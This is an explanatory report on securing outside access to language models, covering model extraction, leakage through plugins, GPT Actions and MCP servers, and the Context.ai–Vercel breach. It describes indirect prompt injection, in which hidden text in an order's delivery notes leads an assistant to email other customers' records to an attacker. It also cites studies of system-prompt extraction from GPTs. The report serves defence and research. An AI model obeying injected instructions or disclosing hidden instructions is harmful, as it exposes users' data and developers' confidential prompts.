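# Securing third-party access to large language models and protecting models against extraction

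## What outside applications can reach, and what can be taken

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, which sets the values of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. People use LLMs to answer questions, write software and do office work. The strongest models cost a great deal to train, and the companies that own them mostly keep the files private. A company that runs a model and sells access to it is called a provider; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Everyone else reaches the model from outside, through software.

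Outside software connects to a language model by one of two routes. A program can send requests straight to the model and use the answers, as a translation website does. Or an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can connect to a program, such as a calendar or document store, and exchange data with it. Confidential material can leave by either route. Securing third-party access means preventing this without blocking useful traffic. Harmful and useful traffic can be hard to tell apart, since a customer who sends ten thousand ordinary questions may be testing a product or copying the model.

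### How software reaches a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so a token with a 90% chance has a log-probability of about −0.11, and one with a 10% chance, about −2.3. Some providers return log-probabilities with the answer, and developers use them to gauge how confident the model is. They are also useful to attackers, because a set of precise numbers carries much more information about the model than the chosen token alone.

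Software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Providers generally charge by the token, so anyone who obtains a key can spend its owner's money.

Most requests begin with a system prompt, in which the application developer tells the model what the product is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. Users do not normally see it. Many models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Most providers now hide the trace from customers, and some return it only in encrypted form.

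A model needs other software to look up an order or send an email. It can output a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and supplies its inputs. The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every assistant.

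Often the tool sits inside somebody's account with another service, and then the assistant needs authorisation. OAuth is the usual mechanism. The user logs in at the other service, reads a list of what the assistant may do there, and approves it. The service then issues a credential that works for those things only, and the user's password never changes hands. That list is the permission scope. "Read my calendar" is a narrow scope, "read, send and delete all my mail" a wide one. (OAuth's own documents call the credential an access token, which has nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.)

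The system prompt, the user's question and content fetched by a tool, such as an email, all reach the model as one run of text. Google's *Risks*, the list of dangers in the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), describes the boundary between instructions and input data in a prompt as "blurry". Prompt injection exploits this blurry boundary by hiding an attacker's instructions in content that the model reads, so that the model acts on them against its user's interests.

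### Calling applications and connected applications

A calling application is outside software that sends requests to a model through its API. A connected application is outside software that an assistant can query or act through. Companies also sell connected applications as connectors, plugins or apps. The two kinds of application put different people at risk.

Whoever runs a calling application chooses the questions, can send as many as their budget and the provider's limits allow, and can record every answer. If they mean harm, they can exploit the model itself, and the provider is the likely victim. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a threat model in which the attacker has black-box access to a target model M. They can submit an input x and receive an output y = M(x), but cannot see the model's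 internal workings, and they may have a query budget B. Defences can be sorted by which of these terms they affect. Prices, rate limits and identity checks act on B, while withholding log-probabilities or altering answers acts on y.

A connected application receives what the assistant sends it, which might be a search term or a whole contract. Its operator does not choose the questions and learns little about the model, so the people at risk are the users. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that a malicious or compromised plugin can inherit an assistant's existing access, for example to files and business software. Voice assistants had this problem before chatbots did. Google cites attackers who uploaded malicious add-ons for Alexa and Google Home and eavesdropped on conversations near the devices. A connected application also returns text for the model to read, so it could carry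 a prompt injection. In principle, an add-on that supplies only weather reports could target the mail that the assistant reads through another connection.

Many products both call a model and have access to users' data. A service that summarises email, for example, calls a model with its own API key and has OAuth access to its customers' mailboxes. If a provider checks such a company only for API misuse, it has not checked what the company does with the mail.

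### What can be taken, and who loses

Model extraction means using a model's outputs to recover its abilities, parameters, hidden text or data. The abilities are the most valuable of these. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model to give similar ones, which is called distillation. This harms the provider, which paid for the original training. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, describes the harm as lost sales, because the thief has unlimited use of the service without paying its owner.

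Hidden reasoning is a similar target, since a trace can teach a student model things that the answer leaves out. Its theft again harms the provider most, though a trace may also repeat confidential text that the user supplied. Parameters are harder to extract. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but they consider partial recovery of key components a real weakness because it can give a competitor an advantage or help an attacker aim other attacks.

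Models also memorise some of their training text, and suitable prompts can extract it. Unusually formatted items such as email addresses and phone numbers are especially exposed, according to the research that Zhao and colleagues survey. The person harmed may never have used an AI product, since a provider's crawler may have collected their phone number from a web page.

A system prompt belongs to the application developer and can take months of trial and error to write. If the developer has also put a password or an internal rule in it, a leak exposes that too.

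Users' documents, meaning whatever people paste into an assistant or let it read through a connection, can also be taken. A leak harms the user and anyone the documents describe, such as the patient in a doctor's notes or the applicant in a personnel folder, who never agreed to share them. Zhao and colleagues sort extraction attacks into those on functionality (where they also put parameters), on training data and on prompts. Users' documents fall outside that scheme because they pass through the model without becoming part of it. Methods built to stop model extraction therefore do little to protect them, and much of their protection depends on ordinary software security, such as controlling who may read which file.

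Google treats theft of the weight files from servers as a separate threat from copying a model by analysing its inputs and outputs. An insider could take the files, as could a hacker who gets into a cloud account, and Google's example is Meta's Llama model, which leaked online. Google also notes that the files are small enough that their size would do little to stop a thief. Defences against the two threats barely overlap, since limiting requests per minute doesn't stop an intruder who has the file, and a paying customer can still try to copy the model by querying it however well its storage is locked down.

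### One question, followed through

Suppose a fifteen-person firm that sells spare parts for espresso machines has a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot is a calling application because it calls a provider's model through the API. It reaches the firm's customer database through a connector that another company wrote, and that connector is a connected application. The firm is the application developer. A customer logs in and types, "Where is my order, and can I get the postage back?"

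The website passes the question to the firm's server, which identifies the customer from the login. The server sends the provider a request containing the API key, the system prompt (which includes a rule that the bot may refund up to €40 without asking a human), descriptions of the available tools, and the question. The provider checks the key, counts the tokens and runs the model. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call to find the orders for that customer number. The provider returns the tool call to the server without the reasoning.

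The server hands the call to the connector, which queries the database and gets back a record. The record holds a name, an address, two orders and the staff note "complains a lot, be careful". The server sends the provider another request with everything from the earlier one plus the record. This time the model answers in plain English, and the customer reads that the parcel left on Tuesday and the postage is being refunded.

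The provider has received nearly everything: the question, the system prompt, the customer's address and the rude note. It is also the only party in the chain that has the reasoning trace. The customer may not know that the provider exists. How long the provider keeps the data depends on its terms and on what the firm has signed.

The firm sees both requests and both responses, but not the trace or the parameters. It may well log all of this to fix bugs, which creates another copy of the customer's address. Google lists such logs, including data that arrives through integrated plugins, as a source of leaks. The connector's maker may also see the query and the record, depending on where the connector runs. Small firms seldom ask about this before installing a connector.

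The database receives only a query from the connector's account. It does not receive the user's question or, if the connector uses one shared account for all customers, the user's identity. So if a cleverly worded message leads the model to request a record using another customer's number, the database will return that record. Google Cloud advises against such shared service accounts for AI agents and recommends passing on the user's identity, which would let the database reject the request.

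The customer sees two sentences but also controls part of the model's input, and can misuse it. They might get the model to reveal the refund limit, then request a €39 refund every week. They might use the chatbot as a free general-purpose model at the firm's expense. Or they might type instructions into the "delivery notes" field of an order, which stay there until the model next reads the record, perhaps while a staff member with wider permissions is using the model.

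### What the standard catalogues call these risks

Security teams tend to describe such problems using terms from a few public catalogues. The best known comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that has long ranked the worst flaws in websites. OWASP (2026) compiled the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications with hundreds of contributors and, for the first time, checked their judgement against a record of real incidents. The top entries are Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency, which means a system has more tools or permissions than its job requires.

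Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on incidents from public vulnerability databases and the rest on a vote among practitioners. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners put prompt injection first, whereas the incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that defenders work hardest on the danger they know best, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in products, and a customer who quietly collects a million answers to train a rival model has not exploited such a flaw. The incident count is therefore weak evidence that extraction is either common or rare.

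Model extraction is hard to find on the OWASP list. An early edition had an entry for model theft, but the next one put extraction through the API under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry about excessive use of resources. System prompts are easier to find. The entry once named for their leakage is now called Hidden Context Exposure and, as Invicti explains, covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else the model receives and the user does not see. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of it. For the espresso firm, that means checking the refund limit in the server's own code, where persuading the model cannot change it.

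Google's SAIF lists 15 risks and assigns each to the "model creator", the "model consumer" who builds products on a model, or both, depending on who can mitigate it. It assigns copying a model through its API, which it calls Model Reverse Engineering, to the consumer alone. This makes sense for the espresso firm, whose open chatbot exposes someone else's model, but is odd for a provider that sells API access directly.

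MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, organises its ATLAS catalogue by what attackers do. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases and added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The July 2026 version grades techniques by maturity, from lowest to highest, as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Extract AI Model is graded Realized, LLM Data Leakage Demonstrated, and Extract LLM System Prompt only Feasible. The last grade looks too low, since Zhao and colleagues cite work in which commercial applications frequently leaked their prompts.

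| What someone takes | OWASP Top 10 | Google SAIF | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Unbounded Consumption (2025 wording) | Model Reverse Engineering | Extract AI Model |
| Hidden reasoning | no entry of its own | no entry of its own | closest: Extract AI Model |
| Parameters, through the API | Unbounded Consumption (2025 wording) | closest: Model Reverse Engineering | closest: Extract AI Model |
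| Training text | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Data Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage |
| System prompt | Hidden Context Exposure | Sensitive Data Disclosure | Extract LLM System Prompt |
| Users' documents | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Data Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Weight files, by break-in | no entry of its own | Model Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means |

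The term "prompt injection" can be confusing because Google and MITRE both use it for a user's own attempts to override a model's instructions and for instructions that a third party has hidden in a document or web page. The hidden instructions are the ones that threaten users' data, and MITRE lists them separately as "indirect".

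## How connected applications leak the data they are given

Every connected application has the assistant send data to a server that the provider does not run, then read whatever comes back. The espresso firm's connector, for example, received a customer number and returned an order record. Data can leak because the application asks for more than it needs, its server is badly protected, its maker is dishonest, or an intruder has taken over the application. The returned text can also contain a prompt injection that makes the assistant send out data from somewhere else.

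### One tool call, step by step

OpenAI opened a store for ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, and the researchers who analyzed those plugins gave the clearest accounts of how a tool call works. Each plugin had two files. The manifest held its name, a description for users, a separate description for the model and a link to a privacy policy. The other file listed the functions on the plugin's server and the fields each function took. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) explain in *LLM Platform Security* that ChatGPT gave the model the description and the function list as soon as the user enabled the plugin, before the user asked anything.

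Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, built a test plugin and recorded its traffic. In their worked example, a user asks about the weather in New York on 7 June. The model compares the question with the plugin descriptions, picks a weather plugin, and copies the location and date its function requires from the question. ChatGPT sends the two values to the plugin's server, which returns the temperature, wind speed, humidity and chance of rain. The model then writes a sentence using this data.

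The application's developer writes the description and the field list, and so influences when the model calls the application and decides what the model looks for in the conversation. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) reports that ChatGPT asks users for consent before it calls an outside service, but that users usually don't know which data it will send.

OpenAI stopped accepting new plugins in November 2023, the month it introduced GPTs, and the plugin store's last day was 9 April 2024. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can customise with written instructions. They reach outside services through Actions, which use the same kind of field list as plugins did. Newer connections often use MCP, whose servers also give each tool a name, a free-text description and a list of inputs. Data takes much the same path in all three systems.

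In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested what data GPTs send to outside servers. They set up three servers, each of which copied an Action from a real GPT and printed every request it received. The weather server received the place name exactly as the user had typed it, and nothing if the user had typed none. The second server had a field called "original_text", with a note asking the model to mask names and other sensitive details, but it received the user's whole prompt unmasked. When the researchers left that field out, no conversation text arrived. The third server copied a CV builder with fields including contact details, salary and past jobs, and the model filled in every field it could from the prompt.

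Three manual tests are a small sample, but they all suggest that the field list determines which data is sent out. Iqbal and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT could add data the user never typed, such as their country and state. Carrillo and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they found GPT creators who relied on notes like the instruction to mask names, apparently believing that the model or the platform would clean the data.

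### Applications that ask for too much

Researchers can measure over-collection by reading field lists if those lists determine what data leaves. Carrillo and colleagues started with 343,122 GPTs, drawn from an April 2024 crawl and an existing dataset. Only 8,192 of them, about 2.4%, had an Action. The researchers could reliably extract fields from 5,286 of these, for a total of 44,102 fields. They labelled 775 fields by hand using 83 categories of personal data, trained a small language model on those labels and used it to classify the rest. The model's macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87, against 0.61 for GPT-4o on the same task.

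The classifier marked 15,392 fields, about 35%, as sensitive or identifying. A selection of the categories shows how mixed that group is:

| Kind of field | Number | Share of all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | 5,083 | 11.5% |
| Web address | 2,568 | 5.8% |
| Language | 2,493 | 5.7% |
| Password | 779 | 1.8% |
| Email address | 654 | 1.5% |
| Location | 380 | 0.9% |
| CV | 134 | 0.3% |
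| Medical history | 98 | 0.2% |

The 35% is a generous count because it includes fields for the user's language, which are hardly a privacy problem, and web addresses, most of which aren't either. Without those two categories the share falls to about 23%. Conversation fields are more worrying, since they can contain anything the user typed. Rare categories can also affect many people. GPTs that send CV data, for example, had 972,649 conversations in total.

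Some GPTs need personal data, as a CV builder needs a CV, so a field for it does not by itself show over-collection. Comparing the fields with the privacy policies that OpenAI requires for Actions gives stronger evidence. Carrillo and colleagues called a GPT's disclosure complete if its policy named every type of personal data it sends, partial if the policy named only some types or was vague, and broken if the policy was missing, was unreachable or did not mention the data. They found disclosure complete for 792 GPTs (15%), partial for 2,258 (43%) and broken for 2,004 (38%), and left 232 unclassified because their policies were not in English.

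The 15% figure overstates how well GPTs disclose what they collect, because 753 of the 792 send no personal data and had nothing to disclose. Of the more than 3,900 GPTs with at least one personal field, only 39, or about 1%, name all the personal data they send. The standard is strict, though, because a policy with the phrase "we may collect your personal information" counts only as partial, as does a parent company's general policy. The count may also contain errors, since a model matched policy wording to data categories and agreed with a human checker about 88% of the time. Still, many creators plainly made no effort. Some linked to Google's own privacy policy, and 142 links went to a Canadian government site that hosts legislation. An earlier study, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), examined 4,592 Actions and found that 5.8% clearly disclosed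 what they collect. Some of the Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI forbids.

Wei and Xue tried to measure unnecessary collection directly. Whether a GPT needs an email address depends on its purpose, and the best evidence of that purpose is its instructions, which serve as its system prompt. These are hidden, so the researchers first extracted them from 10,000 GPTs, sampled across three levels of popularity, between July and October 2024.

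The researchers first asked the GPTs directly for their instructions, then disguised the request as another task, and finally used longer conversations to rebuild the instructions piece by piece. Direct requests worked on 95.1% of the GPTs and disguised ones on another 3.7%. Of the 2,157 GPTs whose instructions explicitly forbade disclosure, 77.5% revealed them when asked directly. The researchers had no original texts to compare against, so they repeated the extraction on 500 GPTs. They mostly got near-identical text each time, which makes it unlikely that the model was inventing the instructions.

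After obtaining the instructions, researchers examined 1,568 GPTs that use outside services and found that 738 (47%) collect conversation text. They then had a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, compare the purpose of 1,293 GPTs with the data they collect. The model flagged 18 as mismatched, and manual checks confirmed eight. One of the eight asked users for a desired password to protect an online CV, although the server generated its own, so anyone who entered their usual password would have disclosed it unnecessarily.

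Eight in 1,293 is well under 1%, far below 35%, mostly because Wei and Xue counted only data with no use in the GPT's stated task. Their figure is also a minimum. They manually checked only the cases the small model flagged, so they do not know how many it missed, and they treated conversation text as typical for a chatbot.

Most popular GPTs send no data to third parties. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that opens each GPT's privacy settings and records the outside domains listed there. Of the 500 most-used GPTs, 409 listed none, 79 listed one and 12 listed two or more. The 91 that listed at least one make up 18% of the sample, compared with 2.4% in the larger collection, so Actions seem to be more common among GPTs that people use. The tool found 109 domains, 92 of which had working privacy policy links. One of the broken links was an unedited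 placeholder. OpenAI required the links but did not review the pages they led to.

### After the data arrives

None of these studies shows what happens to the data next. Carrillo and colleagues excluded storage and later use from their work, and the field lists they read don't show either, so an application that deletes an email address after a minute looks the same from outside as one that sells it. Researchers could test this by submitting marked email addresses and seeing who writes to them, but neither Carrillo and colleagues nor Wei and Xue did.

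Data from a GPT might travel beyond the first service that receives it. Many GPTs connect through intermediaries such as Zapier, where one call can trigger a chain of further services, and the intermediary's general privacy policy doesn't list which ones. WebPilot, a service that fetches web pages, appears alongside more than 60 other Actions. Its operator could in principle combine the data it receives from many different GPTs. It is unknown whether any operator does this.

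Many servers behind connected applications return data to anyone who sends a request, and outsiders can test for this. Yan, Ren and colleagues collected 1,038 ChatGPT plugins and could read the manifests of 368, which contained the addresses of functions meant only for ChatGPT. They sent requests to those addresses and got valid data from 173 plugins. Of these, 141 declared no authentication, 24 required it but returned data without it, and eight returned data when sent a token printed in the manifest. A plugin that returns only public data, such as weather forecasts, leaks nothing this way, so the count is weak evidence of how many plugins exposed private records. OpenAI acknowledged the report but replied that fixing the flaws was outside its scope. On the store's last day, five of the eight tokens still worked.

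MCP servers have the same problem on a larger scale. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system that exposed more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

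The researchers also tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. This sample probably overstates the problem, because they could test only servers that let new client software register automatically and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls. A more lasting concern is that 81 of the 119 connected to other services on the user's behalf. Such a server needs its own authorisation to reach the user's account on a service such as GitHub, and if it stores that authorisation, a break-in at the server exposes that account too.

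Servers also leak data to the model. A tool returns its result as text, and if the developer's code includes a password or an access token in the result or in an error message, the model provider receives that too. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found 1,317 (12.4%) in which credentials or personal data could reach a log, an outgoing request or a tool result. They traced possible paths through the code and did not observe actual leaks. A model that has read a key can repeat it in later answers or in its reasoning, including in encrypted reasoning blocks.

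Many of these servers are also short-lived. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned for public MCP servers several times in July 2026 and found that 41.6% of those online in one scan were gone three days later. Some had probably only moved or closed after a security report, but a user who had given one of them a document would have had no obvious way to ask what happened to it.

### Malicious and compromised applications

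An application can work properly for months and then start leaking data after an update. In 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. It sent email through the delivery service Postmark, which was not involved in the package. The first 15 versions behaved properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that copied every outgoing email to a server owned by the developer. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports about 1,500 weekly downloads before the security firm Koi raised the alarm that September. Downloads include automated ones, so the number of victims is unclear. Checking any earlier version would have found nothing wrong, so approval systems need to watch for later changes.

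A connected application can leak data even when its developer is not the attacker. Context.ai, a small AI company, launched an office suite in June 2025 in which AI agents wrote documents and could act in users' other accounts. To allow this, the company held OAuth tokens for those accounts. Its *Security Update*, published on 19 April 2026, reports that in March it had found and stopped an intruder in its cloud environment at Amazon Web Services. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, with information from the hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

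One of those users worked at Vercel, which runs websites and applications for other companies. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. According to the *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have permitted that.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account and parts of Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a hosted program reads when it starts and which often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker got the variables that customers had not marked. Vercel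 told the affected customers to replace their credentials, later found a few more compromised accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October. It did not publish the number of affected customers.

Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai draws attention to Vercel's OAuth settings. These accounts are compatible, and both problems mattered. With a narrower grant, the stolen token would have opened much less, and the employee's company could have blocked the grant altogether. Some details come only from third parties. Trend Micro reports that the break-in at Context.ai began around February 2026 with password-stealing malware, which neither company's statement mentions. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million.

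The attacker stole credentials in an ordinary way, and nothing in either company's account suggests that they tricked a model. The same thing could have happened to a calendar app. Such a theft can do more harm when it involves an AI tool, because an agent that works across someone's mail, files and calendar needs access to all of them. A small company can therefore end up with access to the data of many larger ones. Vercel warned that the compromise of Context.ai's app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

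### Returned text that carries instructions

An application can also leak data it was not initially given. A customer of the espresso firm could type instructions into the delivery notes of an order. Suppose an employee then asks an assistant connected to the customer database and the firm's email to summarize the day's orders. The database returns the records with the notes included. The model receives the notes as text, just like the employee's request, and may follow the instructions in them. If it does, it looks up other customers and emails their details to the attacker. The employee's permissions allow both steps, so neither the database nor the mail server rejects them.

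The database and email connectors in this example both work as their developers intended. The attacker needs only a way to get text to the model, a connection that can read private data, and one that can send data out. Search tools and tools that fetch web pages can also send data out, because the search query or web address goes to an outside server and can carry stolen text in a field that looks harmless. The model fills such fields with whatever seems to fit, as Carrillo and colleagues saw in their tests.

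In 2023, Iqbal and colleagues listed malicious responses among the ways a plugin could attack ChatGPT, and the weakness remains in MCP. According to Padilla, an MCP agent reads tool descriptions and the contents of resources as "trusted context" before deciding what to send to a tool. Padilla's live tests of 414 public servers found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including prompt templates into which an outsider could insert text that overrides the model's instructions.

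A tool's description can also contain instructions, which the model reads before any call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched a public registry for descriptions containing text that could steer a model and identified six cases. One included an instruction to call a second tool, which marks an email as handled, after the model finished its task. That looks more like clumsy design than an attack, but an attacker could use the same technique to steal data. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a survey of public MCP servers, found that other server operators add advertising to their tool results. The researchers let no model act on the text they collected because it could contain instructions.

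These studies show that data can be stolen this way, but none of them documents a theft from a real user. Such thefts would be hard to count, since the logs would show an authorised person's assistant making permitted calls. The possible loss is easier to estimate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that whoever manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools. Its examples include an email summariser that can also send and delete messages. It adds that permissions tend to accumulate, because developers request more for each new feature and do not give them up when they remove a feature.

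## Vetting connected applications and limiting their permissions

Three parties can reject a connected application before it receives any data. The provider decides whether to list it in a directory, an organisation's administrator decides whether staff may use it, and each user decides whether to connect an account. They base these decisions on different information, but normally none of them sees the code on the application's server or knows what the server does with the data.

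### What each party can check

Outside developers have been able to submit ChatGPT apps for review since 17 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI now packages these apps as plugins, reusing the name of its 2023 system. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer verifies their identity, proves control of the server's domain by placing a code on it, and lets OpenAI scan the tools. They also supply a test account with sample data, a video, five cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not.

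Reviewers can compare each tool's name, description and input fields with the answers it returns for a test account. But they do not receive the server's code, and a dishonest developer could treat the test account differently from real ones. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) found in *Confused ChatGPT* that some ChatGPT apps compose messages to the model while they run, often from text on their own server, so reviewers cannot predict those messages by inspecting the app before publication.

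By default, Anthropic lists a submitted connector with the label Community after an automated scan. Some connectors then go through a slower review, in which staff test every tool, and earn the label Verified. Anthropic warns that even this review "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of its *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed for "quality and security", but the current version says "quality and compatibility". The new wording is probably more accurate, since testing whether a tool works reveals little about how well its server protects data.

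Automated scans can also miss the more common weaknesses. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) ran a pattern scanner over the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, where anyone can publish. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though it would have missed disguised ones. The most common serious problem was a setting that left the server open to outsiders. It affected 9.6% of servers, or about 6.8% after correction for false alarms. A provider that reads only tool descriptions would miss this setting.

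An administrator knows which other applications the organisation has connected, which the provider's reviewers cannot take into account. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor, gives the example of a firm that connects its internal knowledge base and its customer support desk. Each connector could pass review on its own, but together they would let a prompt injection in a support ticket pull an internal article into the reply. Dartmouth, an American university, reviews each application once, and other users can then install it without another review unless its scope changes.

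The service's OAuth screen shows the user the permission scopes, but not the application's tools or where the data goes next. The Vercel employee who granted "Allow All" to Context.ai's office suite was shown a screen like this. If the application adds a tool that fits within a scope the user has already granted, the user doesn't need to see a new screen.

Organisations can now authorise connectors centrally instead of leaving this to each user. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how an administrator authorises a connector once through the company's login system, and members get access when they first log in. Okta is the first login service supported. In Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, the administrator also chooses which permissions Claude may request, narrows them by role and can revoke them centrally. One careful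 decision by an administrator is probably better than many hurried approvals by users, but an administrator's careless decision now affects everybody.

### Directory rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* and Anthropic's Software Directory Policy both require a privacy policy and accurate tool descriptions, limit data to the minimum necessary, and ban advertising and hidden instructions. They differ more on checking developers and handling later changes.

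| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | A verified person or company that proves control of the server's domain | Anyone on a paid plan; developers must control their endpoints, but there is no technical proof of domain ownership |
| Review before listing | Automated checks, then a review team with a test account | Automated scan, then a Community listing; staff test each tool for Verified |
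| Data the application may not collect | Full chat history, passwords, health records, government ID numbers, payment card data | Chat history, Claude's memory, uploaded files, conversation data the tool does not need |
| Broad tools | No generic tool that runs operations not listed for review | No single tool that both reads and writes |
| Payments | Sales of physical goods allowed, money transfers banned | Financial transactions banned |
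| New or changed tools | Available after automated checks | Developers can change tools after review; Anthropic conducts ongoing reviews |
| Move to a new web address | New plugin and new review if the host changes | Existing connections keep the old address and appear as Custom |

Anthropic and OpenAI both require developers to label tools as read-only or destructive. According to Anthropic's review criteria, Claude can run read-only tools without asking for confirmation each time, but always asks before running destructive ones. Developers write the labels themselves, so a false label could remove the confirmation step. OpenAI compares labels with what the tool appears to do, and lists mismatches among the common reasons for rejection. In a help page, Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels, an omission that a careful attacker would not make.

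### The controls in OpenAI's whitepaper

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) describes what happens for business customers after an application passes these checks. The paper is OpenAI's account of its own design and gives no figures for how often the controls stop a leak.

Each user normally logs in at the outside service and approves the scopes there, so ChatGPT can reach only what that person could already open. This is safer than the espresso firm's shared database account. Applications that index a whole organisation's files in advance are an exception. They can use an administrator's credentials, and ChatGPT then applies a copy of each employee's permissions when it searches. It updates the copy hourly, so an employee who loses access to a file might still find it through ChatGPT for a while.

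OpenAI encrypts the credentials and keeps them out of the model's input, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal them. Anthropic also keeps credentials in an encrypted store. In both systems, an injected instruction could still lead the model to make a harmful call that the credentials permit.

Requiring users to confirm write actions is meant to stop such calls. The whitepaper says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything in an outside service, but that administrators can choose among several levels, from confirming every read and write, to asking only before important or sensitive actions, to allowing broader use without routine prompts. The protection therefore depends on the setting. The same trade-off arises in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes automatic approval as the coming default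 on Team plans, with a separate setting for whether members may skip approval of connector tools that write.

Confirming only writes leaves a gap, because a read-only search tool can also send data out in its queries.

Some applications display a form or a map inside the chat. OpenAI runs this interface code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can by default contact only servers the developer declared. OpenAI reviews and logs exceptions and can revoke them. The sandbox does not restrict the developer's own server, which could forward data it receives anywhere. OpenAI advises organisations to treat anything they send to a custom application's server as shared externally.

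The logs record each call's user and application, along with the data sent and returned. OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of entries within 30 minutes and keeps the files for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history must export them. A company could use the logs to see which records a dishonest connector received through ChatGPT. The logs would not capture a theft like the one at Context.ai, since someone with a stolen token can contact the connected service directly, without going through ChatGPT.

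Administrators can set tighter limits with parameter constraints, which restrict what the model may enter in a tool's fields, for example by allowing email only to approved domains. For twelve popular applications, including Gmail and Slack, they can limit external calls to approved domains. A company can also claim its email domain so that employees cannot connect its systems to personal ChatGPT accounts. The controls on custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT do not directly govern the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

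A custom MCP application is one that an organisation connects itself, usually by entering a server's address. OpenAI states that it "does not vet or certify" these applications. In business workspaces, only an owner or administrator can add one. OpenAI screens the application's prompts, blocks known malicious domains and monitors tool calls, and it lists administrator approval of new or changed tools among its safeguards. Anthropic does not review connectors with its Custom label either. The customer is then the only reviewer, which is difficult for a small firm.

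Administrators may not have actively chosen even the listed applications. Since summer 2026, OpenAI has set up new Enterprise and Edu workspaces with a group of popular applications already enabled, and it advises administrators to review the list before giving staff access.

### Why approval goes stale

A remote application runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it after approval. According to *MCP-38*, MCP has no built-in integrity check for tool definitions (the name, description and input fields that the model reads), and client software did not alert users when a definition changed.

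PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 (37%) of the 2,517 connectors the company tracked in the Claude and ChatGPT directories changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and requested 86 new permission scopes. Twenty-one read-only connectors, 16 in ChatGPT and five in Claude, gained tools that could create, edit or delete content. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32 and from one scope to 34.

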